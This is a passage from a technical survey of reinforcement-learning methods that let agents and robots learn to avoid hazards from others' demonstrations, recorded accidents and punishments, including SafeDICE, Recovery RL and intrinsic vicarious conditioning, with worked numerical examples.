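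These learners also came to depend on company. After about 500,000 episodes, one was improving with experts present but getting worse alone, because it no longer explored when there was nobody to follow. It recovered when three quarters of its training episodes were solo, and then did better alone than agents that had never had company.

### Copying moves or raising values

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, compared two simple ways of using a demonstrator and measured what remained after it left. The first, decision biasing, acts on the learner's choices:

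π(a|s) = (1 − ω) π_own(a|s) + ω π_soc(a|s)

Here π_own is the probability that the learner would choose action a in state s if left to itself. π_soc is 1 for the move that takes it closest to where it last saw the demonstrator, and 0 for every other move. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the demonstrator counts. Value shaping acts on the learner's values instead:

Q(s_D, a_D) ← Q(s_D, a_D) + κ

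Whenever the demonstrator takes action a_D in state s_D, the learner adds a fixed bonus κ to the value it gives that action there.

Keßler and colleagues combined each method with two kinds of learner. A model-free learner keeps only a value for each action. A model-based learner also builds a map of where each action leads and simulates moves on it between real ones, so one discovery can change its values in many places. For comparison, they also tested both learners without a companion.

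The world was a 10 by 10 grid divided into four quadrants, which the program rotated and rearranged for each simulation. Each quadrant had its own walls and one special square. The four special squares gave rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75, with some random noise added. Every action that earned nothing gave a reward of −1. An episode ended at the first positive reward or after 40 actions, so a learner that reached the 25 square could not go on to look for the 75. The demonstrator, a model-based learner, had already practised for 120 episodes. The learners spent ten episodes with it and ten without it. Keßler and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of three experiments.

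While the demonstrator was present, all the learners that used it earned more than the two that learned alone, and those with value shaping did as well as the demonstrator. After it left, the learners with value shaping kept up their performance, but the model-based learner with decision biasing kept improving and overtook them. The performance of the model-free learner with decision biasing collapsed, falling below that of the model-free learner that had always learned alone. Its performance collapsed again in the second experiment, where two rewards swapped places when the demonstrator left, and in the third, where the starting squares moved by one.

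Keßler and colleagues think this happened because decision biasing keeps a learner close to the demonstrator's routes, so it learns little about the rest of the grid. Without a map, it cannot work out what to do once the demonstrator has gone. Their tuning may have made the collapse worse, because they chose the social learners' settings to maximise reward over only the ten episodes with the demonstrator, but tuned the lone learners on all twenty. The experiments did not test how any of the learners would cope with a change in the walls.

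### Avoiding a danger without learning about it

Nothing in that grid could destroy an agent, but we can work out how the two methods would affect a learner at a ledge. Suppose an inexperienced learner is equally likely to stay on the path or step onto the ledge, and the demonstrator stays on the path. With ω at 0.8, decision biasing raises the learner's probability of staying on the path to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. When the demonstrator leaves, the probability returns to 0.5 because decision biasing hasn't changed the value the learner assigns to the ledge.

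Value shaping lasts longer, but it may not last long enough. If κ is 2 and the learner sees the demonstrator choose the path three times, the value of the path rises from 0 to 6, while the ledge stays at 0. With the softmax formula and β at 0.3, the learner will choose the path 86 per cent of the time. But if the path gives no reward, the learner's own trips along it reduce its value. With a learning rate of 0.5, three trips bring the value down to 0.75, and the learner chooses the path only 56 per cent of the time. It will keep to the path in the long run only if the path leads to a real reward.

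The bonus is the same whatever happens next, so a demonstrator that walks off the ledge makes walking off more attractive to the learner. Decision biasing has a similar problem. In the simulations, if the demonstrator's episode ended first, its last position remained the learner's target, so a learner on the path would head for the spot where the demonstrator had crashed.

Most of these methods reward an agent for following someone competent. The agent avoids a danger because the demonstrator avoids it, and never learns that the danger is there. This works while the demonstrator is present and wants to go to the same place. If a new charger appears on the far side of the ledge, the agent has learned no reason to avoid the direct route. Goal Cycle is a partial exception because its learners adjusted to what happened to the expert, though they learned an order in which to visit the goals.

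Research on robots that learn from videos of people also emphasises reaching goals. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models on ten tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm. On an uncluttered table, one model succeeded in every trial at both closing a drawer and pushing a cube, but no model stacked three cups in more than about 12 per cent of trials. Models scored by reaching each task's goal, and none of the tasks tested whether a robot that had watched an accident would avoid the same one.

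### Judging another's outcome by one's own rewards

To learn from an accident, an observer needs some way to score it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent train a model that predicts its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. The agent then applies the same model to somebody else's experience:

r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o′_j)

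Here f_i is agent i's reward model, trained only on i's own experience. The terms in brackets are what agent j saw, what it did and what it saw next. The result, r̂_ij, estimates the reward i would have received for that step. During training, the agents receive each other's observations and actions but never each other's rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues use these estimates to make agents cooperate. In one of their games, Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If enough agents pull it at once, a door opens, and every agent at the door earns 10 points. Agents that maximize only their own reward never learn to pull the lever. In two of the versions where agents also count others' estimated rewards, the group earned the highest possible total, as it did when agents were given each other's true rewards.

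However, an agent can recognise only the kinds of outcome it has experienced. Agents that had never reached the open door had no reward to recognise, so their concern for others had no effect unless the researchers added an estimate of future rewards. The same would be true of harm. If a robot has never fallen and has received a reward of 0 at every step, a model that always predicts 0 fits its experience perfectly. The model would predict 0 again when shown another robot's fall, or perhaps some arbitrary number, since neural networks are unreliable on inputs unlike those they trained on. The robot could learn by falling a few times itself, but watching was supposed to prevent that, and falling would not help if the fatal state carried no reward.

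Harms that an agent has experienced can still be hard to learn from if they are rare or extreme. Mohamed and colleagues stored each agent's rewarded and penalised steps separately, because an agent that stops encountering an event may lose the ability to recognise it. In another of their games, Commons Harvest, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and can fire a beam that penalises its target by 50. The reward estimates were least accurate in this game, partly because the beam's penalty dominated what the model learned.

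One part of the method could register a death even if the reward model gave it a score of 0. It compares what happened to the other agent with what the observer would have expected in its place:

δ = r̂_ij − V_i(o_j) + γV_i(o′_j)

V_i is the observer's own estimate of future reward, and the last term drops out if the other agent's episode ends. Suppose the observer has learned to expect 0.86 from a position near the ledge because a charger is further on. If another robot falls from there, δ is 0 − 0.86 = −0.86. This value reflects the lost reward from the charger but includes no information about the harm. The method therefore requires the observer to expect reward from that position and to detect that the other robot's episode has ended. Mohamed and colleagues used the score to make agents more considerate and did not test whether it could teach them to avoid a place.

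The estimates are also wrong about the other agent if it values things differently from the observer. In one test, two of five agents valued apples twice as highly as the rest, and the others' reward models could not detect this. The error would matter less for an observer learning about a hazard, since it needs to know how the event would affect itself.

### Choosing whom to watch

When several demonstrators are available, a learner also has to decide which to use. Price and Boutilier's observer could take the beginning of a route from one demonstrator and the end from another, by choosing at each state the one whose next step promised most. It could do this because it knew its rewards in advance. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, deal with a learner that doesn't. It repeatedly chooses among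 several actions with unknown payoffs (a bandit problem, named after slot machines). It sees what others choose but not what they earn, and they may have different aims or no skill at all. The learner gives each of them a score:

Z(i) = Σ π_own(a) × π_i(a)^(1/c)

π_own(a) is the probability that action a is the best one, judging by the learner's own results so far. π_i(a) is an estimate, based mainly on recent choices, of how likely agent i is to choose a, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all the actions. The learner scores its own judgement in the same way and goes by whichever score is highest. If that belongs to somebody else, it combines their apparent preferences with its own instead of copying them outright.

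Suppose c is 0.5 and the learner gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being best. A companion that chooses the first action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time scores about 0.41. The learner's own judgement scores 0.16, and a companion that chooses at random scores 0.11. A companion therefore scores highly only if it is decisive and favours actions that have worked for the learner.

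In simulations with ten actions, the learner identified one useful companion in a group that also contained three agents that always chose the worst action and two that chose at random. When its only companion was useless, it soon relied on its own judgement and did about as well as it would have alone. A rival method that assumes others tend to choose well did badly with useless companions, though it usually outperformed the learner when the companion was perfect.

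Because of this caution, the learner can't follow even a perfect expert from the first trial. It needs some results of its own before it can tell whose choices suit its purposes. If one of the ten actions were lethal, it might die before it had worked out whom to trust.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) avoids this difficulty by telling the learner who the experts are. In its game, wizards hold amulets, and participants can use a step to watch another character instead of moving. An expert goes straight to the right wizard. A novice starts with the nearest wizard, so its first move gives no information about where the amulet is, but an observer can rule that wizard out if the novice leaves without an amulet.

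A simpler rule is to follow only those doing better than oneself. *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging while whom to follow emerges only in company* (2026) uses the term payoff selectivity for this tendency, which varies from person to person. The rule protects an observer from bad guides, but it also directs attention away from anyone who has come to harm. Attention can also narrow for less sensible reasons. The language-model agents in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) kept returning to a few peers, possibly in part because of their order in a list.

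Mirzaei and colleagues' learner also ignores its worst companions, although it could learn from them. Once it has enough results of its own to recognise an agent that always chooses the worst of ten actions, it could rule out that action without trying it again. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work to extend the method so that a learner can detect hazardous behaviour in others and avoid it.

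## Staying away from what went badly for another agent

*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) takes the most direct approach to learning from a bad demonstrator, which is to reverse imitation. The observer earns extra reward for going where the demonstrator did not go.

### Imitation in reverse

Many imitation learners work by comparing how two agents spend their time. Write d_π(s) for the share of its time that the observer spends in state s under its policy π, and d_D(s) for the demonstrator's share. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

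D(d_π‖d_D) = Σ d_π(s) × log[d_π(s) / d_D(s)]

The sum runs over all states. The divergence is zero if both agents divide their time in the same way, and it grows as the observer spends more time in places the demonstrator rarely visited. Suppose the demonstrator spent 80 per cent of its time in the left room and 20 per cent in the right. An observer that splits its time equally has a divergence of 0.22, and one that reverses the demonstrator's proportions has a divergence of 0.83.

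An imitator tries to make this number small. Venuto and colleagues want it large, but their observer also has a task to do. They therefore look for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its distance from the demonstrator. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the constraint a weight, β, and add it to the objective:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] + β D(d_π‖d_D)

The first term is the expected return and the second is the weighted divergence. The observer needs only a recording of the states the demonstrator passed through, not its actions or rewards. Nothing in the recording marks those states as bad, so the designer has to decide which demonstrator the observer should avoid.

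The published pseudocode adds the weighted divergence to PPO's advantage estimate at every step. Adding the same number at every step would not favour one action over another on average. The added term can steer the observer only if it differs between states, as the logarithm in the formula does.

This version needs an estimate of how often each agent visits each state, which is impractical when the observer sees through a camera, because it hardly ever records the same picture twice. For images, Venuto and colleagues train a neural network on what the demonstrator saw, so that it assigns a probability ρ(x) to any image x. If the network trained on x once more, that probability would rise to ρ′(x). The rise is small for a familiar image and large for a strange one, so it can stand in for a count:

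G(x) = log ρ′(x) − log ρ(x)

N(x) = 1 / (exp[kG(x)] − 1)

bonus(x) = β / √N(x)

N(x) is called a pseudocount, and k is a scaling factor that shrinks as the number of training images grows. If kG is 0.01, the pseudocount is about 100, as if the demonstrator had seen the image a hundred times. With β at 0.1, the observer's bonus is 0.01. If kG is 0.69, the pseudocount is about 1 and the bonus is 0.1. The observer receives this bonus at every step, on top of any reward from the task.

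### Faster learning, with reservations

Venuto and colleagues tested the first version in six grid worlds containing lava. Entering the lava ended the episode with zero reward, so these worlds had non-descriptive terminal states. They trained demonstrators to walk into the lava, with a separate demonstrator for each lava cell in worlds that had several. They then used 100 recorded runs to estimate where the demonstrators spent their time, either by averaging the visits or by training a neural network to generate similar ones. The table shows how many thousand frames (single steps) each learner needed to reach 85 per cent success, averaged over 20 random seeds.

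| Environment | Plain PPO | Avoidance, averaged visits | Avoidance, neural estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinHallwaysGrid | 27 | 37 | 26 |
| SuperFlowerGrid | 972 | 304 | 640 |
| SuperGrid | 178 | 106 | 162 |
| LavaCrossingGrid-1 | 891 | 855 | 842 |
| LavaCrossingGrid-2 | 436 | 423 | 418 |
| LavaAvoidanceGrid | 70 | 48 | 68 |

The simpler variant cut the training needed in SuperFlowerGrid by more than two thirds. In LavaCrossingGrid-1, even the better variant reduced it by only about 5 per cent, and in ThinHallwaysGrid the simpler one was slower than plain PPO. These figures are averages from the best settings the researchers found, with no measure of spread, so the small differences could easily be due to chance or tuning. Maps of where the trained agents went show them keeping one cell further from the lava. However, the researchers compared the number of training frames rather than deaths,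 so an agent that learned faster may still have walked into the lava many times during training.

The image version produced much larger gains in three simulated 3D worlds, including Sidewalk, the pavement environment that Sanchez and colleagues later used. Venuto and colleagues urge caution about these results because plain PPO never learned the task from some of the chosen random seeds. They also note that the road in Sidewalk fills the left side of the world and entering it ends the episode, so an agent that avoids the road is confined to a narrow strip where the goal is easy to find.

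Another possible explanation is that a positive bonus at every step rewards staying alive, regardless of where the demonstrator has been. An agent that steps into the road loses all its later bonuses, which acts as a penalty for dying that the environment itself lacks. Plain PPO received no bonus. A fairer comparison would have given it a constant one, to separate the effect of rewarding survival from that of watching the demonstrator.

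### Blame for the whole route

Suppose a corridor of eight cells ends in a fork, with lava on the left and the goal on the right. A demonstrator walks the corridor a hundred times and turns left into the lava every time. Only that last turn is fatal, and an observer has to walk the same eight cells to reach the goal.

With β at 0.1, each corridor cell has a pseudocount of 100 and a bonus of 0.01, the same as the lava cell. If the goal cell has a pseudocount of 1, its bonus is 0.1. The observer therefore has a reason to turn right at the fork, but an equally strong reason to stay out of the corridor. A side room next to the start, which the demonstrator never entered, also gives a bonus of 0.1 a step. Ignoring discounting, twelve steps in the side room yield 1.2, which is more than the observer can get by walking to the goal (0.18 in bonuses plus a task reward of at most 1).

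This is a form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many steps caused an outcome. A smaller β makes the side room less attractive but also weakens the warning at the fork, so Venuto and colleagues had to tune this weight. Their agents sometimes followed the demonstrator's route for a while before leaving it, and the method worked best where the lava was in a separate area, such as a room with one entrance.

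The demonstrators also made the problem easier than real accidents would. They had learned to seek lava and headed straight for it, but most accident victims are on their way somewhere useful. The more sensible the victim's route, the more of it an observer will want to use.

Avoiding the demonstrator's states can also lead the observer into a different hazard. If the fork has a third exit that nobody has tried, the observer gets the same large bonus there as at the goal, even if there is a pit behind it. The observer therefore can't use the bonus to tell a safe place from one without a record.

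### Subtracting the bad runs

Most later work trains the agent entirely on recordings, so the agent harms nobody while learning, although the recordings may include past accidents. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) considers a small set of runs labelled as having broken a safety constraint, such as black-box data from crashed cars, alongside a large unlabelled set of both safe and unsafe runs. Each label applies to a whole run and indicates that something in it was bad.

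They explain why simply maximising the divergence from the bad runs is unreliable. The divergence has no upper limit. If the observer spends any time in a state that the bad demonstrator never visited, the formula divides by zero, and a learner can pursue ever larger values instead of sensible behaviour. Their alternative is to work out what the safe runs must look like and imitate those. If a share α of the unlabelled data is unsafe, then

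d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N

d_P = (d_U − α d_N) / (1 − α)

Here d_U, d_N and d_P describe how often each state and action occur in the unlabelled, unsafe and safe runs.

Suppose half the unlabelled runs in the corridor turn left and half turn right. Every run visits nine cells, so each corridor cell has a share of 1/9 in both the unlabelled and the unsafe data. The lava has a share of 1/18 in the unlabelled data and 1/9 in the unsafe data. With α at 1/2, the subtraction gives each corridor cell (1/9 − 1/18) / (1/2) = 1/9, the lava 0 and the goal 1/9. A safe run divides its time in the same way, so the corridor is not treated as a hazard.

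The learner isn't given α, so Jang and colleagues estimate it as the smallest value of d_U/d_N, which in this example is 1/2, at the lava. The estimate is accurate as long as unsafe runs often do something that safe runs almost never do.

SafeDICE's weakness is that it assumes every run is either safe or dangerous. Real recordings contain many degrees of risk, and a moderately dangerous run that differs from the labelled ones will count as safe. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) reports tests in which SafeDICE often did little better than copying all the unlabelled runs. The paper promotes a rival method, but other researchers have reported the same result.

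UNIQ goes back to maximising a distance from the bad runs, but uses a different measure, which includes a term that constrains the learned rewards. It counts a run as undesirable if its total cost exceeds a threshold. In the test environments, simulated robots incur costs by entering hazardous areas or touching obstacles. In the easiest version of a task where a robot presses a series of buttons, the average cost was 92.9 with copying all the runs, 66.5 with SafeDICE and 12.2 with UNIQ. But the return, which measures how well the robot did its job, also fell, from 25.9 with copying to 8.8 with UNIQ. For a car-like robot doing the same task, the return fell from 14.1 to 2.3.

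These robots were safer partly because they did less. Hoang and colleagues explain that the actions UNIQ avoids were also the ones that earned rewards. They acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions and leave extracting them to future work. In the easiest version of a task where the robot moves to a series of goals, however, UNIQ reduced the cost from 42.7 to 23.5 while the return fell only from 26.8 to 20.7.

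Adding good demonstrations makes it easier to tell which part of a bad run to avoid. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) train an agent to minimise its divergence from good runs minus a fraction of its divergence from bad ones. They prove that this objective is convex as long as the bad runs get no more weight than the good ones. In the corridor, the good and bad demonstrators visit the first eight cells equally often and differ only after the fork, so comparing them gives the agent no reason to avoid those eight cells.

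The experiments used 18 sets of recordings from simulated walking, handling objects and kitchen work. Each learner had one labelled expert run, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's, the method averaged 94.1 with the bad runs and 78.8 without them. This is good evidence that bad examples add information that a good example lacks. But the bad runs were mostly random or mediocre performances, and none of the tasks measured whether the agent avoided a danger.

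### A cost for each step

Another way to solve the credit problem is to learn how dangerous each individual step is, even though the labels apply only to whole runs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, train a network to give each state and action a cost between 0 and 1, so that the labelled bad runs have higher total costs than unlabelled ones. The network's probability that a bad run costs more than another run is

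P = 1 / (1 + exp(C_other − C_bad))

where each C is the total cost of a run. Training raises P. In the corridor, both totals include the same eight cells, which cancel out. Only the difference between the left and right turns remains. If both turns start with a cost of 0.5, P is 0.5. Raising the left turn to 0.9 and lowering the right to 0.1 increases it to 0.69, while changing the cost of the corridor does nothing.

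The comparison fails if the other run is also bad, and the learner cannot tell whether it is. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of runs. If only a tenth of the unlabelled runs are safe, a group of 64 still has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least one safe run. Averaging over a group also helps when the learner trains on short segments, some of which come from harmless parts of bad runs. In a swimming task with a speed limit, larger groups led to fewer violations of the limit until the improvement levelled off.

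A few months later, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) dropped the assumption that unlabelled runs are either safe or unsafe. It learns its costs from a similar ranking, then trains a second network to predict the total cost that will follow each action. The agent copies the unlabelled runs except where that prediction is high. On six tasks, it was about as safe as a learner that had the true costs and rewards. However, only three of those tasks had obstacles, boundaries or dangerous areas, and the other three involved speed limits.

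OSIL still needs enough bad examples. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced them from 50 to 20, 10 and 5 in one navigation task, performance gradually worsened, which they attribute to the smaller sets covering fewer kinds of bad behaviour. Small sets are also more likely to contain misleading coincidences. If all five agents that were harmed by lava had happened to walk along the left-hand wall, and most other agents hadn't, OSIL would wrongly attribute some of the harm to the wall.

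No comparison of this kind can warn about a hazard that is missing from the labelled accidents. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, avoid the problem by labelling safe runs instead. Their learner has recordings of a cautious demonstrator, which may be slow, and of a skilled one, which may be reckless. It stays as close as possible to the skilled demonstrator's behaviour, but may only take actions that the cautious one took in the same kind of state:

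minimise D(d‖d_skilled), with d(s,a) = 0 wherever d_cautious(s,a) = 0

The restriction limits where the learner may go and what it may do there, but not how often, so it doesn't have to move as slowly as the cautious demonstrator. The only sign that an action is bad is its absence from the safe recordings. At the fork, this learner would therefore avoid the untried third exit, which would have attracted the observer designed by Venuto and colleagues.

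Seo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an ideal solution has a high probability of never entering an unsafe region. They also trained a real mobile robot this way from recordings of people steering it. However, the learner treats anything missing from the safe recordings as dangerous, so it will give up harmless shortcuts. It also assumes that everything the cautious demonstrator did was safe, so it will treat a dangerous ledge as safe if the demonstrator got across it by luck.

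### Recorded violations

The credit problem is much easier if the recording shows exactly when things went wrong. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, label every recorded state with c, which is 1 if the state violates a constraint, such as hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. From these labels they train a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation:

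Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here γ_risk is a discount factor for danger, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume that a violation ends the episode with no further reward, as a fall does for the robot on the ledge. But c is separate from the reward, so the critic can learn from such an ending even though an ordinary learner would learn nothing from it.

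In the earlier corridor example, with γ_risk at 0.8, the lava has a risk of 1, turning left at the fork has a risk of 0.8, and turning right has a risk of 0. If the agent turns at random, its average risk at the fork is 0.4. Stepping forward from the previous cell then has a risk of 0.32, and stepping forward from the first cell has a risk of 0.08. If the agent stops turning left, the risk along the whole corridor falls to zero.

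Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over to steer the agent towards safety whenever the risk of the first policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the left turn would trigger the switch, so the agent could explore the corridor freely.

Before the agent started learning its task, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the second policy on staged accidents. In the navigation tasks, they placed an agent in various spots and sent it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to remove a red block without toppling others, they guided the arm to the block and added random movements. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot, with three runs per method, it achieved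 about three times as many.

Most of the rival methods also used the recordings, so those ratios do not show how much the recordings contributed. Removing parts of the system in the block task tested this better. Performance was much worse without the recorded accidents, but fell much less without further safety training on the agent's own experience. The system also worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000.

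This is the most direct evidence among these methods that recorded accidents can replace much of an agent's own experience of danger. But the conditions were favourable, because the accidents happened to the same kind of robot in the same surroundings and somebody had marked each one. The learner did not have to recognise harm or work out how it would apply to a different body. The agents still committed some violations while learning. If a hazard destroys the robot, somebody would have to lose robots to make the recording, or stage the accidents in a simulator.

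### Watching others being punished

An agent can also learn what to avoid by seeing which acts other agents punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built a group of agents that learn separately but can all see every punishment. Each agent trains a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. The agents developed shared norms, and the researchers investigated when these norms helped the group.

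Here the punishment is the signal, so no agent needs access to another's rewards. If the punishment comes soon after the offending act, it can also be more precise than a label on a whole run. But punishment shows what the group disapproves of, which may not be dangerous. Because each agent also helps punish others, a group could keep enforcing a pointless prohibition, much like an arbitrary avoidance tradition.

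The advantage of punishment for physical hazards is that it can come before the harm. If agents punish anyone who steps onto a ledge, an observer can learn to stay off it before anybody falls, provided those agents already know the ledge is dangerous.

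## Turning stored demonstrations into reward

In June 2025, Sanchez and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology published a method that can learn from an accident when the only record is a few camera images and a label marking the outcome as bad. Recovery RL could not learn from such a record, because its safety critic also requires the robot's action at each step and the exact time of the violation. The group's May 2026 version, which they call intrinsic vicarious conditioning, also learns from good outcomes. A neural network stores the records, and the agent receives an intrinsic reward or penalty whenever its recent experience resembles one of them.

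### Storing a demonstration

In the 2026 version, a demonstration τ is a short sequence of observations with one number attached:

τ = (o₁, o₂, …, o_T, v)

Each o is something the demonstrator saw, such as a camera image. T is the number of observations, which was 3 in all the experiments. The communicated value v is negative for a bad outcome and positive for a good one, and its size indicates how bad or good the outcome was. The record contains no actions or rewards.

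An encoder, written CE, compresses the images into a list of numbers called an embedding:

e_τ = CE(o₁, …, o_T)

e_t = CE(o_{t−2}, o_{t−1}, o_t)

The second line applies the same encoder to the observer's own last three observations, so similar experiences should produce similar embeddings, whoever had them.

The encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes in the images one at a time and carries information forward from each to the next:

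C_t = f_t ⊙ C_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ C̃_t

h_t = u_t ⊙ tanh(C_t)

C_t is the information carried forward, C̃_t is the new information that could be added, and h_t is the network's output. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates f_t, i_t and u_t contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much the network keeps, adds and outputs, respectively. In an ordinary LSTM, each gate is a single layer of weights. Sanchez and colleagues instead make each gate a small network so that it can combine an image with the previous output and what the encoder last read from its memory.

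They also define how much value each observation in the demonstration should carry:

V(o_t) = k × γ^(T−t) × v

Here k is the trust coefficient, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. With v at −1, k at 1 and γ at 0.99, the three observations have values of −0.98, −0.99 and −1. The discount makes little difference over such a short sequence, and the program never calculates it. Sanchez and colleagues expect the embeddings themselves to reflect how close each moment is to the outcome.

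The network then writes the embedding to an external memory, a table M with 128 rows:

M_t(i) = M_{t−1}(i) + w(i) × e_τ

The weight w(i) sets how much of the embedding is written to row i. The rule for choosing rows comes from *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016), in which the network writes either to the row it has used least or to the one it used most recently. The table stores only the embedding, so the network has to learn the link between embeddings and outcomes separately, in its weights.

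### From resemblance to reward

While the observer acts, the network compares its latest embedding with every row of the memory. The similarity kernel K gives each row a share of the total, and the network retrieves a blend of the rows in those proportions:

K(i) = exp(cos(e_t, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(cos(e_t, M(j)))

m_t = Σ_i K(i) × M(i)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. A classifier then looks at the observer's embedding and the retrieved memory side by side:

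p_t = softmax(W[e_t; m_t] + b)

W and b are learned weights. The result, p_t, contains two probabilities that add up to 1, one that the observer's recent experience belongs with the bad demonstrations and one that it belongs with the good ones. The intrinsic reward depends on these probabilities:

r_vic = Σ_ω 1[p_t(ω) > θ] × v_ω × p_t(ω)

The sum runs over the two classes ω, bad and good. Each class has a value v_ω, and θ is the inhibition threshold. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

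Suppose the bad class has a value of −1 and the threshold is 0.6. If the classifier is 0.7 confident that the agent is doing what the demonstrator did before its accident, the gate is 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1 × −1 × 0.7 = −0.7. If the confidence is 0.5, the gate is 0 and the agent receives 0.

With a threshold below 0.5, both classes can contribute to the reward at once. For example, if the bad class has a value of −1 and a score of 0.7, and the good class has a value of 1 and a score of 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 produces a reward of −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. A low threshold also penalises experiences that the classifier rates as probably safe. At a threshold of 0.25, a 30 per cent resemblance to an accident subtracts 0.3 from the reward.

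Finally, the agent adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one:

r̄ = r_ext + α × r_vic

PPO trains on the total r̄ as it would on any other reward. The weight α sets how much the demonstrations contribute to it. Sanchez and colleagues report neither α nor the sizes of the values they used, which makes the experiments harder to reproduce.

The method requires the largest extrinsic reward to exceed the largest intrinsic one, so that the agent's own results can overrule a mistaken warning. But this requirement compares single steps, and penalties add up over several. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, α is 1 and the bad class has a value of −0.5, which meets the requirement. If the way to the goal includes five harmless steps that the classifier flags with a confidence of 0.7, the penalties total 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, and the agent does better by staying away.

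### The two programs

The published pseudocode has two parts, which run one after the other. The first trains the memory network on the demonstrations:

1. Encode a batch of demonstrations.
2. Read from the memory, then write the new embeddings to it.
3. Predict whether each demonstration ended well or badly.
4. Compare the prediction with the sign of v, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.
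5. Go through all the demonstrations 150 times (for Sidewalk) or 300 times (for a driving game), then freeze the network.

The second trains the agent:

1. Choose an action, and receive the next observation and the extrinsic reward.
2. Pass the latest observations to the frozen network.
3. Calculate the intrinsic reward, add it to the extrinsic one and store the total.
4. After every 400 steps, update the policy with PPO and discard the stored experience.

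Sanchez and colleagues match these operations to the four processes in Bandura's account of learning from a demonstrator, but call the fourth reinforcement instead of motivation.

| Process | What it means for a person | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Watching the demonstrator closely | Encodes the demonstrator's observations |
| Retention | Remembering what happened | Writes the embedding to the memory |
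| Reproduction | Carrying out the behaviour | Recognises that the agent's own recent experience resembles a stored one |
| Reinforcement | Having a reason to act on what one has learned | Adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one |

Reproduction has changed the most. This agent gets a warning only after it starts repeating the demonstrator's behaviour, and the warning takes time to have any effect. An episode in Sidewalk lasts at most 150 steps and PPO updates the policy only every 400 steps, so at least two episodes will end before any penalty can change what the agent does. Accidents in those episodes would already have wrecked a physical robot.

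A robot that can't restart after a fatal mistake would need to check each move with the network before making it, as Recovery RL does with its critic. The current network doesn't allow this, because it scores what the agent has just seen and doesn't take the agent's next action as input. The robot would also need a way to predict its next image.

### Why the penalty needs a gate

Without a gate, the penalty can drive the agent towards the hazard, just as the small step penalty made the robot on the path better off falling. This can happen even though the penalty is smaller when the classifier is unsure. The pseudocode in the 2025 paper leaves out the gate and multiplies the probability of bad behaviour by its value, but the paper's experiments did use a threshold.

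Suppose the classifier is never less than 0.5 confident that something is wrong, and the bad class has a value of −1. The agent then loses at least 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost of living for n steps at that rate is

0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99)

An agent accumulates a penalty of about 38.9 if it survives a full episode of 150 steps, but only about 4.8 if it dies at step 10. If death carries no reward, the agent does best to die early. A goal reward of 1 wouldn't change this, because reaching the goal at step 30 would bring 13.0 in penalties and a reward of only about 0.75 after discounting.

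With a threshold of 0.6, those steps at 0.5 carry no penalty. If the classifier flags only the last three steps before the accident, with a confidence of 0.7, the penalty is about 1.9 for dying at step 10 and 0 for surviving, so the agent now has an incentive to survive.

Sanchez and colleagues call the constant penalty a living cost and use it to explain why their earlier method, which compared single images with stored ones and had no threshold, performed poorly. Theory supports this explanation. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and for which death is worth 0. They proved that the agent will take any action that leads to certain, immediate death if all its rewards are negative, but will avoid such actions if its rewards are never negative and some alternative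 has positive value. Subtracting 1 from every reward between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to make an agent that avoided death seek it.

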